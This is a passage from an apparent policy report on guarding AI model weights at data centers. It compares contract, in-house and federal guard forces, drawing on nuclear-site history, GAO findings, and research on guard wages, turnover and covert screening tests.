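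A broader count leans against contractors, though how strongly is unknown. NRC's *Power Reactor Inattentive Officer Findings* lists 26 cases between 2004 and 2007 in which guards were inattentive or not ready to respond. Contract forces account for 18 and in-house forces for eight, excluding Peach Bottom, which was still pending. Comparing rates requires knowing how many plants each kind of force guarded. Wackenhut alone guarded 30 in 2005, according to the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2005). The Congressional Research Service figure of about three exercises per site implies a little under 60 sites, so Wackenhut guarded roughly half.

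Contractors' rate of findings was more than double the in-house rate if they guarded half of the sites, and about equal to it if they guarded 70%. Wackenhut was presumably not the only contractor, so the true ratio may well be between these two. The list also includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and at Peach Bottom that depended on a guard with a cell phone.

It seems that in-house employment gives a company the power to fix a guard force, but that the company still has to use that power. Exelon had its own security manager before the switch and learned little from him or her. The vendor manager Amazon sought in Oregon would be in a similar position. Such an employee is useful only if they can visit unannounced, talk to guards without their supervisors present and get a bad guard removed.

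### When the company doesn't own the risk

In-house guards do better in the model because their employer bears the harm from cutting corners. A data center operator that guards someone else's weights mostly doesn't bear that harm. In the earlier example, if the in-house manager worked for an operator and the $90,000 of expected harm fell on a developer renting computers there, the operator and its manager would have the whole $100,000 saving to share. A manager who got only a quarter of it would earn $25,000 for $20,000 of effort, so the operator would end up with the cheaper guards, just as it would under a contract. The operator also has no reason to pay for better checks on technicians unless the developer pays it to.

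Operators have their own reasons to prevent theft. They could lose tenants if a theft were traced to their guards, and the chips in their buildings are also worth stealing. But to the developer, an operator with in-house guards is still a contractor, with many of the same temptations as a security firm.

To get the full benefit, the developer would have to employ the guards itself, and it can do that only at sites it controls. Hart and colleagues observed that the right to use a facility for a period may matter more than who owns it, so a developer that leased a whole building could bargain for the right to run its security. At a place like Ellendale, it would need the consent of two other companies. In a shared building like the one in Ashburn, the other customers would be unlikely to accept a competitor's guards at the front door. The developer might still get permission to post its own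 guards outside its cage or hall, but someone else's guards would decide who reached them.

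## The case for a government guard force

A developer doesn't bear all the harm of a theft. If a hostile state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or banks, most of the victims will have no connection with the company that trained it. Even a developer that owns its building and employs its own guards will therefore tend to spend less on guarding than the public would want. A government has more reason to take the wider harm into account. It can also give guards powers that a company can't, and at a place like Ellendale its guards would not answer to any company in the chain of contracts.

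The closest precedent is the protection of weapons-grade plutonium and uranium at sites owned by the US Department of Energy. A theft there could also be a national disaster, and the government owns both the material and the land. Yet it has left the guarding to private contractors, after considering a federal force several times.

### The guards at six nuclear sites

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) describes the forces at the six sites that were expected to keep such material for the long term. In September 2008 they had 2,339 unionized officers and 376 supervisors, working under three types of contract:

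| Who employed the guards | Sites | Unionized officers |
|---|---|---|
| A security firm hired directly by the government | Y-12 (Tennessee), Savannah River (South Carolina), Nevada Test Site | 1,233 |
| The company that operated the site | Pantex (Texas), Idaho National Laboratory | 756 |
| A security firm hired by the site's operator | Los Alamos (New Mexico) | 350 |

The guards at Pantex and Idaho were in-house from the operator's point of view, though GAO counts all six forces as contractors. Los Alamos was most like Ellendale because the government had no direct contract with the firm that supplied the guards.

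These guards did a different job from the officers Securitas sought in North Dakota. Only 110 of them held unarmed posts, checking badges and escorting visitors. The others prepared to use rifles, machine guns, grenade launchers and armored vehicles to fight off a paramilitary attack. New guards took a basic course of 9 to 16 weeks, depending on the site, followed by yearly refresher training and mock battles.

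Top pay ranged from $18.81 an hour for unarmed officers at Savannah River to $26.11 for special response officers at Los Alamos. Over a 2,080-hour year, that is about $39,000 to $54,000 before overtime, compared with the 2009 average of $24,450 for contract guards in general. A government can evidently get well-paid, heavily trained guards through a contractor.

The government can also give a contractor's guards legal powers. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the nuclear guards may use deadly force to protect the material and may arrest people for certain crimes, though they seldom make arrests. GAO found that guards at the six sites had not made an unassisted arrest under federal authority in more than 25 years, since Pantex guards arrested some trespassers in 1983. A guard at a commercial data center has no such special authority, but Congress could presumably grant it without putting the guard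 on the federal payroll.

The department did employ one armed force directly, the 363 federal couriers who move nuclear weapons and material by road. They had 21 weeks of basic training and spent about a third of their time in training afterwards. They are a poor test of federal employment, though, because driving a convoy on a public highway is a different job from defending a fenced site.

### The strike at Pantex

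The regular guards at Pantex, where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons, went on strike for 44 days in 2007. The dispute grew out of the Department of Energy's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The department first added guards and overtime, then decided it needed a force closer to a military unit. A 2005 policy put more weight on tactical training and divided armed guards more strictly by fitness.

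Guards in "offensive" positions, who would move around and fight attackers, had to run a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds each year and sprint 40 yards from a prone start in 8 seconds. Guards in "defensive" positions, who would hold a fixed post, had to run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds and do the sprint in 8.5 seconds. Pantex at first classed all its positions as offensive, so an older guard who could still hold a post but not run the mile in time risked losing the job.

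At about the same time, the department was trying to limit what it would owe for contractors' pensions and retirement health care, so guards faced both a shorter career and a less secure retirement. A guard who failed the tests could in theory move to an unarmed post, but Pantex had only one such position in 2008. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for the 29 Recommendations* (2011) acknowledged that guards saw the new policy as demanding more of them while putting less emphasis on training. It attributed part of the conflict to misunderstandings about the policy.

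The settlement let some guards meet the lower standard, and the department withdrew its pension policy. By September 2008, 285 of the 533 guards at Pantex held defensive positions. Later reviews supported a mostly defensive posture at the most critical sites, so the original classification may have been stricter than security required.

At Pantex, the site's operator seems to have employed the striking guards itself, though the strike is often used as an argument against security firms. Moving guards from a security firm to an operator therefore doesn't remove the risk of a strike. Federal employment would remove the guards' legal right to strike, but not the grievances that lead to strikes.

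### Five criteria

After the strike, a coalition of guard unions pressed for a federal force. GAO identified five criteria that officials, contractors and unions used to compare the options:

| Criterion | For keeping contractors | For a federal force |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and quality | Managers can hire and dismiss guards faster | Early retirement would help keep the force young and fit |
| Consistency between sites | Contractors can adopt common standards too, and sites have different needs | Common training and equipment would let guards reinforce or transfer to other sites |
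| Oversight | Central control could slow down site operations and confuse responsibilities | The department would have direct control and know more about the guards |
| Strikes | Replacement guards can cover a strike | Federal guards can't legally strike |
| Cost | Budgets are flat and a transition could be expensive | Security this important should not depend on saving money |

GAO concluded that neither option was clearly superior, since each had advantages that offset the other's, and that either could work if well managed. Good management could contain problems such as strikes. GAO also warned that comparing the best version of one option with the worst version of the other could exaggerate their differences. A contractor can offer early retirement if the government pays for it, and a federal agency can leave daily decisions to managers at each site.

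The argument about consistency had some merit. The six sites used three models of handgun and four types of grenade launcher, and differences in training made it hard to send guards from one site to another during a strike. But the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, was already starting to buy equipment centrally, which did not require the guards to change employers. It predicted that this would cut equipment costs by 20% by 2013.

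NNSA's administrator wrote in 2009 that the agency had shown it could manage strikes with replacements, though this was the agency's judgment of its own performance. In *Nuclear Security*, testimony to the Senate, Aloise (2010) relayed a union warning that unresolved disputes could lead to strikes in 2012 at Pantex, Savannah River and Y-12, which together had more than 1,500 of the guards.

Nobody had a reliable comparison of costs. GAO gave up on making one because the costs depended on choices the department hadn't made, such as whether to hire more guards or keep paying for overtime, which could account for about half of a guard's pay. The cost of early retirement is easier to estimate. A pension that allowed it cost the government 24.9% of an employee's basic pay, compared with 11.2% for an ordinary federal pension. At $25 an hour, the difference is about $7,100 a year per guard, or nearly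 $17 million for all 2,339. The department was spending more than $430 million a year on guards across all its sites, so the better pensions alone would have added less than 4%.

GAO mostly weighed opinions and personnel rules. It also noted that the contractor forces had performed effectively in most inspections, though one site was rated "needs improvement" in 2008. There was no federal force at a fixed site to compare them with.

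### Why federal guards might have earned less

The unions wanted federal status largely for its retirement benefits. Some federal employees with physically demanding jobs can retire at 50 after 20 years of service. But the guards would probably have joined the government as ordinary security guards, who don't qualify. Congress would have had to pass a law to include them, as it did for the nuclear couriers in 1998.

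Many guards would also have taken a pay cut. GAO asked two federal personnel offices which pay grades the guards would fall into, then compared the top rates. Federal pay could match the contractors' top rates for special response officers at three sites and for ordinary offensive guards at one, but only under certain assumptions. Most contractor guards reached top pay within three years, while a federal employee could take up to 18 years to reach the top of a grade.

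Some guards might not have been hired. They would have had to compete for their own jobs, and veterans had first claim on federal guard positions. Even a law granting early retirement could have excluded older guards, since jobs with that benefit often have a maximum entry age of 37. The federal personnel office also strongly opposed giving credit for past service. Without that credit, a 45-year-old guard who got an age waiver would complete the 20 years required for early retirement at 65, three years after becoming eligible for an ordinary federal pension.

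These obstacles mattered most to an existing workforce. A new federal force for AI sites would have no contractor guards to convert unless it took over sites already in operation, and Congress could write new pay and pension rules for it. If Congress didn't, the retirement problem would remain. GAO's *Federal Police Officers* (2025) found that the government's roughly 12,600 police officers still generally lacked the enhanced benefits, and some agencies said this made it harder to recruit or keep them.

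### From recommendation to rejection

The Energy Department studied federalization in 1992 and 1997 without adopting it. In 2004 a study group recommended it, mainly because the guards' work had become more like combat than industrial security. The watchdog group POGO, which supported the change, quoted a memo from that October in which two senior officials argued that people asked to kill or die for their country deserve the government's full support. This argument is about what the government owes its guards and doesn't show that federal guards would protect a site better.

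The 2004 study endorsed the idea "in principle", as the Department of Energy later put it, but also found serious practical barriers. The department put off a decision. Two further studies in 2008 did not resolve the barriers, and the department formally dropped the option on January 13, 2009. Glenn Podonsky, the department's chief of health, safety and security, signed both the 2004 and 2009 memos.

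The department argued mainly that switching to a federal force would be costly and would improve security little, if at all. It also thought it could get most of the benefits through better contracts. The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because GAO couldn't establish what a federal force would cost. The argument about contracts is stronger, because common equipment, better pensions and more unarmed posts didn't require a new employer.

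Both sides testified at a March 2010 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Protective Forces at the Department of Energy* (2011). Mike Stumbo, a Pantex guard who led the union coalition, argued that protecting nuclear weapons is inherently a government job and conflicts with a private firm's pursuit of profit. He said recruits from the military often left for police jobs after the government had paid for their training and security clearances. Podonsky replied that federal hiring rules could discourage the existing guards from staying.

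They were closer than this suggests. A joint group of officials and union leaders had made 29 recommendations on careers and retirement, and Stumbo said that carrying them out would leave no significant problem. He was willing to accept private employment if it came with federal-style retirement benefits. According to GAO, the department later revised its fitness and medical rules to help experienced guards stay, and studied eight possible retirement plans. The studies did not themselves provide pensions, which the guards had wanted most.

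### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. Early on July 28, 2012, three activists cut through three fences and reached the building where the plant stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the walls and hammered on one. Y-12 was due to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found failures by almost everyone involved. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another camera showed the intruders, but the guard operating it didn't notice them. A second guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who sometimes turned up at night without warning.

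The first guard to reach the scene told investigators that he didn't notice the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* describes him as the one guard who did his job and was fired for it. The inspector general's account supports a less favorable view of his response, but it also shows that firing him could not have fixed much.

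Splitting responsibility between two contractors made things worse. The security firm WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under one government contract, while the site's operator, B&W Y-12, maintained the cameras and alarms under another. When equipment broke, the guards were supposed to check in person, so the operator could leave a camera unrepaired while another company's guards did the extra work. The guards may also have stopped taking alarms seriously because false ones were so frequent.

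In 2005 the inspector general found that WSI's guards at Oak Ridge had received about 40% less combat refresher training than planned, and that some had signed attendance sheets for training they hadn't had. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported separately that, after the break-in, an inspector found a test in a WSI official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. A client can write training hours and tests into a contract, but it still has to check that the records are accurate.

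Federal officials had not checked closely. Their favorable reports on Y-12 relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Some officials believed that new oversight rules barred them from intervening over repairs while guards were compensating for the broken equipment. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) traced part of this to reforms between 2009 and 2012 that cut back the department's inspections and gave contractors more freedom to accept risks.

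It is hard to say whether federal guards would have done better. They would have given the department a source of information other than its contractors' reports. But they would have depended on cameras that B&W maintained, unless the government had also taken over the equipment. They would also have faced the same budget. WSI had ended nightly interior patrols after NNSA told the site to plan for lower security spending, and a federal manager might have made the same cut.

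The government responded by putting the guards and the cameras under one company. It first made WSI a subcontractor of B&W. In September federal officials recommended ending WSI's contract, which then covered about 500 guards, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract* (2012). B&W took over the force that fall, which ended the split, even though B&W had been responsible for the broken camera.

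NNSA then included the guards in the next operating contract, which covered both Y-12 and Pantex, to give the sites what officials called "unity of command", as reported in Oak Ridge Today's *Security breach given due consideration in Y-12, Pantex award* (2013). Consolidated Nuclear Security, a group of four companies, won the contract. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0001942* forbids it to subcontract the guard force. One of the four, SOC, is itself a security firm, but the group as a whole is answerable for the guards, the cameras and the site.

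The worst known failure of contract guards at a US nuclear weapons site led the government to choose in-house guards employed by a private operator. Later changes also kept the sites under private management. NNSA canceled a second joint competition for Y-12 and Pantex and planned a separate operating contract for each, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. These contracts alone don't establish who employs every guard in 2026, but they show no move toward a federal force.

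### Limits on contract guards at military bases

Congress has been stricter with the Defense Department. The 1982 ban on contract guards at domestic bases later became permanent law. The department generally may not hire contract security guards for military installations. The exceptions cover some overseas sites where soldiers would otherwise have to do the work, government-owned sites that private companies operate, and guard work that was already under contract in September 1983.

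The law doesn't apply to the Energy Department. As a result, soldiers and other government employees generally guard a nuclear weapon on a military base, but a contractor's employees guard it when it goes to Pantex for maintenance. The history of the two departments explains this more than any difference in the danger does.

The ban shows that Congress will sometimes require government guards, but it is weak evidence that they perform better. Government employment clearly resolves only one of the worries behind the ban, the risk of strikes. The ban also applies to the Defense Department's spending, so it might not stop a private company that leased land on a base from paying its own contract guards.

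### AI data centers on government land

That distinction matters because the government has begun to offer its land for AI. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites where it would invite companies to build data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River, and Paducah in Kentucky. Contractor forces already guard nuclear material near the first three. In October the Air Force offered to lease land on five bases. The White House's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies.

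These initiatives concern land, construction and technical standards. None of them, as announced, would have the government employ the guards around a private developer's weights. If a data center were on a base, the government guards at the gate would keep most strangers away. But the tenant might still hire a security firm to work inside its own fence, and the developer would then face much the same chain of contracts as at Ellendale.

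Going further and posting government guards inside private data centers would raise the objections the Energy Department raised in 2009, along with some new ones. The guards would depend on doors and cameras that belong to someone else, as at Y-12. Someone would have to decide whether taxpayers or developers should pay. A developer might also worry about the government itself, since armed federal employees beside its computers would make it easier for officials to seize the weights or press for access to them. Foreign customers of a shared data center could have the same worry.

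The number of guards needed depends mostly on how many places hold the weights. At 50 data centers with 40 guards each, as at Ellendale, the government would need 2,000 guards, almost as many as protected the six nuclear sites. The Energy Department limited the number of guards it needed partly by moving nuclear material to fewer, better protected places. A developer that serves millions of users from many data centers can't easily do the same, though it could keep its most dangerous unreleased models at one or two sites. Government guards would be much easier to justify at those sites than at every data center that runs a commercial chatbot.

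Even at those few sites, the government could start by setting requirements for private guards instead of creating a new workforce. The Energy Department's contract guards undergo continuing checks of their physical and mental reliability, and managers must remove them from duty at once on credible evidence of a problem. They train to federal standards and face federal inspections. The government could require the same by law of guards at these AI sites while leaving them on a company's payroll. After Y-12, though, it would be unwise to let the company assess its own compliance.

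## Does outsourcing lower pay and retention?

A law or contract that sets standards for private guards can also set their pay. The case for doing so depends on how much less security firms pay than other employers for the same work, and on whether guards stay longer when they are paid more. GAO found that contract guards earned on average about a third less than federal guards, but outsourcing may explain only part of that gap.

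### The same guard under two employers

Dube and Kaplan (2010), in *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?*, tried to isolate the effect of the employer. They used data from 1983 to 2000 from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. It records both industry and occupation, so they could count guards employed by protective services firms as outsourced and those employed directly by, say, a hospital or factory as in-house. The outsourced share of guards rose from 40% to 50% over the period.

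Contract guards earned an average of $8.50 an hour, compared with $10.84 for in-house guards. Fewer contract guards had finished college (20% versus 28%) or belonged to a union (6% versus 14%), and either difference could explain lower pay. But after Dube and Kaplan adjusted for these differences, and for age, race, sex, part-time work and location, the pay gap was still about 20%.

Dube and Kaplan used official figures on which industries buy guard services to check whether contract guards earn less only because low-paying industries outsource more often. In that check, the pay gap grew to 24%. If anything, industries that had paid guards well were more likely to outsource the work, presumably because they had more to save.

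In-house guards may also have been better at the job in ways the survey doesn't record. The survey covers each person twice, a year apart, so Dube and Kaplan could follow guards who moved between the two kinds of employer. The same guards earned 8% to 12% less in contract jobs. These lower figures are probably closest to the effect of outsourcing itself, but they come from a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of about 12% runs from roughly 1% to 22%.

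Benefits didn't make up for contract guards' lower pay. About 60% of in-house guards had health insurance through their employer, compared with 38% of contract guards. Among guards interviewed twice, working for a contractor lowered the chance of having this insurance by 14.5 percentage points.

### A smaller gap in Brazil

Guo, Li and Wong (2022), in *Domestic Outsourcing and Employment Security*, had much better data: records of nearly every formal job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. In their latest version, from May 2026, outsourcing lowers guards' pay by only 1.3% and cleaners' pay by 11%. The table shows how much less outsourced workers earned in the two countries:

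| Workers | Comparing similar people | Comparing the same people in both kinds of job |
|---|---|---|
| US guards, 1983–2000 | 20% | 8% to 12% |
| US cleaners, 1983–2000 | 4.5% | 4% to 7% |
| Brazilian guards, 2003–2010 | 14% | 1.3% |
| Brazilian cleaners, 2003–2010 | 18% | 11% |

(Both studies measure the gaps in logarithms, which slightly overstates the larger percentages.)

In both countries, the guards' pay gap shrinks when the researchers follow the same people over time, so part of it reflects who takes contract jobs. The remaining gap is much smaller in Brazil. One likely reason is that Brazilian guards need training the government requires and earn about twice as much as cleaners, so a security firm can't easily replace them with cheaper, untrained recruits. Brazilian law also stops companies from cutting pay by dismissing workers and rehiring them through a contractor for the same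 job.

In the US figures, guards earned more than cleaners and also lost more from outsourcing. This doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' view that outsourcing costs low-paid workers most. Dube and Kaplan found most of the US loss in the middle and upper parts of the pay range, probably because the minimum wage protected the lowest-paid workers.

A US data center is closer to Dube and Kaplan's setting, though their data are more than 25 years old. Other estimates reviewed by the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, include a German one in which workers' earnings fell by 10% to 15% after their employers outsourced food, cleaning, security and logistics jobs. A preliminary US study that tried to repeat the German analysis found a loss of 2% to 5%. A reasonable guess is that outsourcing lowers a US guard's pay by about 5% to 10%, much less than the one-third difference in GAO's averages.

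In the Brazilian records, 38% of contract guards' jobs ended within a year, compared with 47% of in-house guards' jobs. This also contradicts what organizations told GAO, which was that they thought turnover was much higher among contractors. Contract guards were less likely to lose their jobs and drop out of formal work, too. Guo and colleagues suggest that a security firm can move a guard it no longer needs at one client to another, which most in-house employers can't do.

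That is good for the guard but may not help the client. Guo and colleagues cite a large Colombian security firm that moved 2% to 4% of its workers between clients each month. If the firm picked those workers at random, between a fifth and two-fifths of its workforce would change sites at least once a year. The firm would count all of them as retained, but the clients they left would have to get used to someone new.

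### Fewer hours for the same contract

Contractors can also save money by cutting workers' hours, which doesn't show up in hourly pay. *Cutting hours through outsourcing* (Godechot and Lojkine, 2026) used French records from 2001 to 2019 to follow 4,558 workers whose jobs in cleaning, catering or security moved to a contractor. Their yearly earnings fell about 10% below those of similar workers, and the gap was still there seven years later. Lower hourly pay accounted for only one or two percentage points of it. Most of the gap came from lost hours, as the outsourced workers worked 1 to 1.5 fewer hours a week and 3 to 10 fewer days a year.

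Interviews at cleaning and catering contractors suggested why. Several firms bid for each contract, and they often lower their price by planning fewer hours at the site. The remaining staff then work harder, and quality falls.

Only 606 of the workers went into security, where hours are harder to cut than in cleaning. A cleaner can cover a floor faster, but someone has to be at a gate at all hours. A bidder can still cut hours for shift handovers, paid training and supervision, and it could rely on part-timers. Before allowing for leave, a round-the-clock post takes 4.2 guards working 40 hours a week or 5.6 working 30, and each needs a background check and a badge. A client that chooses mainly on price should therefore specify these hours too.

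In France, industry-wide agreements, including one for security, require a firm that wins a site from a competitor to take over the workers already there. A similar term elsewhere would let a data center change security firms without exposing its layout and routines to a whole new group of people.

### What US guards earn now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted nearly 1.3 million US guards in May 2025. Their median wage was $18.28 an hour and their average was $20.42. The median for police patrol officers was $36.64, about twice as much, so a guard who can get a police job has a strong reason to leave.

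Figures by industry are a year older. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers* page reports that contract firms employ 59% of guards and paid them a median of $37,530 in May 2024. That was 15% less than in health care or education, where guards earned about $44,100, but 4% more than in retail. In-house jobs therefore don't always pay better, and a data center operator that hired its own guards could pay them more or less than a contract firm would.

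Turnover is harder to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 162,300 openings a year for guards and casino surveillance staff, equal to 13% of the jobs. Most of these openings come from people who leave the occupation or stop working. The measure doesn't count guards who move from one security firm to another, though the client still has to adjust to a new guard.

The evidence on turnover at particular employers is local or secondhand. *The Impact of Wages and Turnover on Security and Safety in Airports* (Gallear, 2017) describes a Port of Seattle study of airport jobs that affect safety and security, including guarding, baggage handling and wheelchair services. Annual turnover ranged from 25% to 80% across employers, and some workers changed contractors for an extra 50 cents an hour. Neither these figures nor the ones that organizations gave GAO come from data centers.

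### The raise at San Francisco airport

San Francisco International Airport provides a better test of whether pay or the employer matters, because pay rose sharply while the employers stayed the same. In 2000 the airlines were still responsible for screening passengers and hired security firms to do it. Screeners started at close to the minimum wage and received only a few hours of training. The airport then required firms whose workers affected security to pay at least $10 an hour with benefits, or $11.25 without.

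Reich, Hall and Jacobs (2003), in *Living Wages and Economic Performance*, surveyed the airport's employers about April 2000 and June 2001, before and after the change:

| Job | Average hourly pay | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Screener | $6.45 to $10.00 | 94.7% to 18.7% |
| Cabin cleaner | $9.95 to $11.45 | 16.3% to 9.2% |
| Baggage and ramp worker | $10.50 to $12.40 | 36.9% to 27.8% |
| Customer service agent | $10.30 to $12.00 | 36.2% to 34.6% |

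The screeners' average pay rose by 55% and their turnover fell by 80% in fifteen months, though they still worked for contractors. The other three groups got raises of 15% to 18%, and their turnover fell by 5% to 44%.

Besides the change in pay, the airport required health benefits or extra pay in their place, 40 hours of training and a high-school education for new recruits. About 2,400 workers at the airport gained union representation. The local economy was also slowing, and by spring 2001 the area was losing jobs, which would have made people less willing to quit any job.

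One contractor's experience suggests that the economy was not the main reason. The contractor had more than ten times as many employees at San Francisco's airport as at a nearby airport where pay had stayed low, but the same number of vacancies at each. San Francisco attracted 10 to 15 applications for every one or two at the other airport. The employer and the regional economy were the same, so the difference probably came from San Francisco's better pay and conditions.

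More applicants also let firms be choosier. One screening manager told Reich and colleagues that the firm had made its entrance exam harder and was "much pickier". Gallear reports that the share of recruits who failed training fell from 13% to 2%. A larger pool of applicants matters for vetting, because a firm with only one applicant for a post will be tempted to overlook a gap in that person's history.

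The airport's badge records show a much weaker effect than the employers' survey. Reich and colleagues used the records to estimate average annual turnover over the previous three years. For screeners, it was 39% in the three years ending November 2000 and 40% in the three years ending May 2001. These figures don't contradict the survey, because a three-year average responds slowly to a recent change and turnover across all the jobs rose more over the same months. But they give little support to a fall in turnover as large as 80%.

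Turnover may also depend on who employs the workers. In the same badge records, United Airlines replaced 12% of its baggage and ramp workers a year, while other employers replaced 39%. United hired these workers directly and offered better careers. Many were also waiting for back pay under a new union contract, which gave them an unusual reason to stay. Before the raise, airline service contractors paid 59% to 73% of what airlines paid their own employees in the same jobs, so pay could explain much of the difference in turnover.

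Pay and conditions seem to matter more than who employs the guards. Contractors can pay well when the client insists, as the Energy Department's contractors did at the nuclear weapons sites. Pay is also much easier to specify in a contract than alertness, and the client can check it against payroll records. But the contract has to set the guards' wage, not just the hourly price the contractor charges.

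### What a similar raise would cost

A 55% raise would have taken the median US guard's pay in May 2024 from $38,370 a year to about $59,500, roughly the minimum for the best-paid tenth of guards. For a force of 40, the size Securitas planned at Ellendale, the extra wages would come to about $844,000 a year before payroll taxes and benefits. That is less than 0.2% of the average annual rent of about $467 million that Applied Digital expects from its first two leases there.

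Lower turnover would offset part of the cost of higher pay. Reich and colleagues estimated that replacing an average airport worker costs $4,275, mostly by adapting studies of hotels and other low-wage employers. If 40 screeners got the San Francisco raise and their turnover fell as much as the employers reported, the firm would save about $130,000 a year on replacements but pay about $295,000 more in wages. Across the whole airport, the estimated savings covered about 15% of the direct cost, so the case for higher pay depends mostly on better security.

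A smaller raise may reduce turnover much less. The screeners went from near the bottom of the labor market to the same hourly pay as many other airport workers, whereas a guard earning $18 an hour starts from a different position. Gallear cites national research in which a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced turnover among restaurant workers by only about 2%.

### Forty guards over three years

Turnover determines how experienced a guard force is and how many people pass through it. Suppose a site has 40 guards and immediately replaces any who leave, and that every guard is equally likely to leave at any moment, at a rate of r departures per guard per year. The share of guards with less than t years' service then settles at 1 − e^(−rt). After T years, 40 + 40rT people will have held the job on average, including the original 40.

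At 100% turnover, r is 1. The share with under six months' service is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, and 40 + 120 = 160 people hold the job over three years. At 20% turnover the share is about 10%, and only 64 people hold the job:

| Annual turnover | Guards with under six months' service | Guards with over three years' service | People who hold the job over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (5%) | 30 | 52 |
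| 20% | 4 (10%) | 22 | 64 |
| 35% | 6 (16%) | 14 | 82 |
| 100% | 16 (39%) | 2 | 160 |

Each new hire raises the risk of employing the wrong person. Suppose, for illustration, that one recruit in 500 would help a thief and passes the background check. The chance that a site employs at least one such person over three years is about 12% if it employs 64 people in that time and 27% if it employs 160.

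High turnover also makes careful vetting harder to sustain. If a thorough check takes three months, a site with 40 guards needs ten recruits waiting for clearance at any time when annual turnover is 100%, but only two when it is 20%. An employer short of ten guards will be under pressure to let people start early, as the Army did. Repeat checks also do less good, because at 100% turnover about two-thirds of guards would leave before the SL5 draft's thirteen-month recheck.

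Former guards know things that an attacker would pay for, such as where the cameras don't reach, when shifts change and how long the response to an alarm takes. They still know these things after their employer cancels their badges. After three years, a site with 40 guards has 120 former guards if annual turnover is 100%, and 24 if it is 20%. The knowledge goes out of date as equipment and routines change, though probably more slowly at a finished building than at one under construction.

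New guards also know less. After a month in a shared building like the one in Ashburn, a guard still can't recognize most of the people who belong there. The Seattle study recorded 12.7 security violations per 1,000 workers among new employees and 7.1 among those with at least a year's service. If guards followed the same pattern, a force with 100% turnover would commit about 10.6 violations per 1,000 and one with 20% turnover about 8.1. The high-turnover force would commit roughly 30% more violations, but 2.5 times as many people would learn the site. The number of people the site has to trust may therefore be a larger danger than beginners' mistakes.

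In practice, departures aren't spread evenly. In Seattle most of them were at entry level, so a site with high turnover may have a stable core of veterans and a few posts that it keeps refilling. San Francisco's badge records fit this pattern. In June 2001, 47% of screeners had been in their jobs for more than two years, a larger share than would have remained if turnover had been constant at near 95% a year before the raise. Another 16% had under six months' service, which in the simple model corresponds to turnover of about 35% a year. That is well below the rate that employers reported before the raise but almost twice the rate they reported after it.

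Uneven departures would leave fewer beginners on duty than the table suggests, but they wouldn't reduce the total number of people who work at the site. Moves between clients would increase it. If a firm with 20% annual turnover also moved 4% of its guards to other clients each month, the top of the Colombian range, about 120 people would work at a 40-guard site over three years, assuming none of them came back. A client that asked only about turnover would expect 64. It could find the actual number by checking its own records for how many different people have held a guard's badge.

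## Which guards perform better when tested?

Pay and turnover matter to a developer mainly because they affect how well guards do their job. Covert tests, in which an investigator tries to get past the guards without warning, are the most direct way to measure this. US agencies have run them on contract guards at federal offices, staff at veterans' hospitals, and both private and federal screeners at airports. Only the airport tests compare private and government employees doing the same job under the same rules. The two groups performed about equally well, though the government keeps the detection rates secret.

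### Contract guards at federal buildings

In 2024, GAO investigators tested the contract guards who screened visitors at 14 federal buildings, 11 of them high-risk. In each test, an investigator carried a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. The guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025).

The Federal Protective Service (FPS), which oversees these guards, gets similar results from its own tests. It recorded 529 tests in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. GAO set aside 41 because of problems with the records, and found that guards had missed the item in about half of the other 488. In earlier FPS tests, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found 18 of 53 items, or 34%. Guards may have improved since then, or the later items may have been easier to find.

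FPS guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors over the same four years, but nobody could count the items they missed. If visitors' items were as hard to find as the testers', the guards missed roughly as many as they found.

FPS learned little from the failures. Its records listed "human factor" as the cause in more than 80% of cases, though the written accounts often described a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a badly done second search. Security firms decided how to retrain guards, and their choices were inconsistent. After missing a mock bomb, some guards took a course on detecting explosives, others took one on searching sensitive areas of the body, and others repeated the whole screening course. Since August 2023, FPS officials have had to approve each firm's plan.

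It is also hard to tell whether the guards who failed were qualified. FPS began deploying its Post Tracking System in 2018 to confirm that every guard was trained, certified and cleared before taking a post. In an April 2022 trial, the system failed 782 of 1,487 required tasks. FPS had spent about $27 million on it by 2024 and still relied on paper logs. When GAO ran its covert tests, FPS officials could not use the system to find out who was on duty or what training they had.

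FPS later said it had fixed most of the problems, but it gave GAO no documents to show this. In May 2026, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open, including one to decide whether to repair or replace the system.

The agencies that occupy the buildings knew even less than FPS. Managers at the Internal Revenue Service told GAO they often learned weeks later that a guard post had been empty. FPS holds the contract with the security firm, so these agencies are in much the same position as a company that rents computers in someone else's data center.

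### In-house police at veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) protects its hospitals and clinics mostly with its own police. It has more than 4,300 officers, security specialists and investigators, and about 800 contract guards. GAO tested 30 VA facilities in 2025, and the results in its *Facility Security* (2026) look much worse than those at the federal offices.

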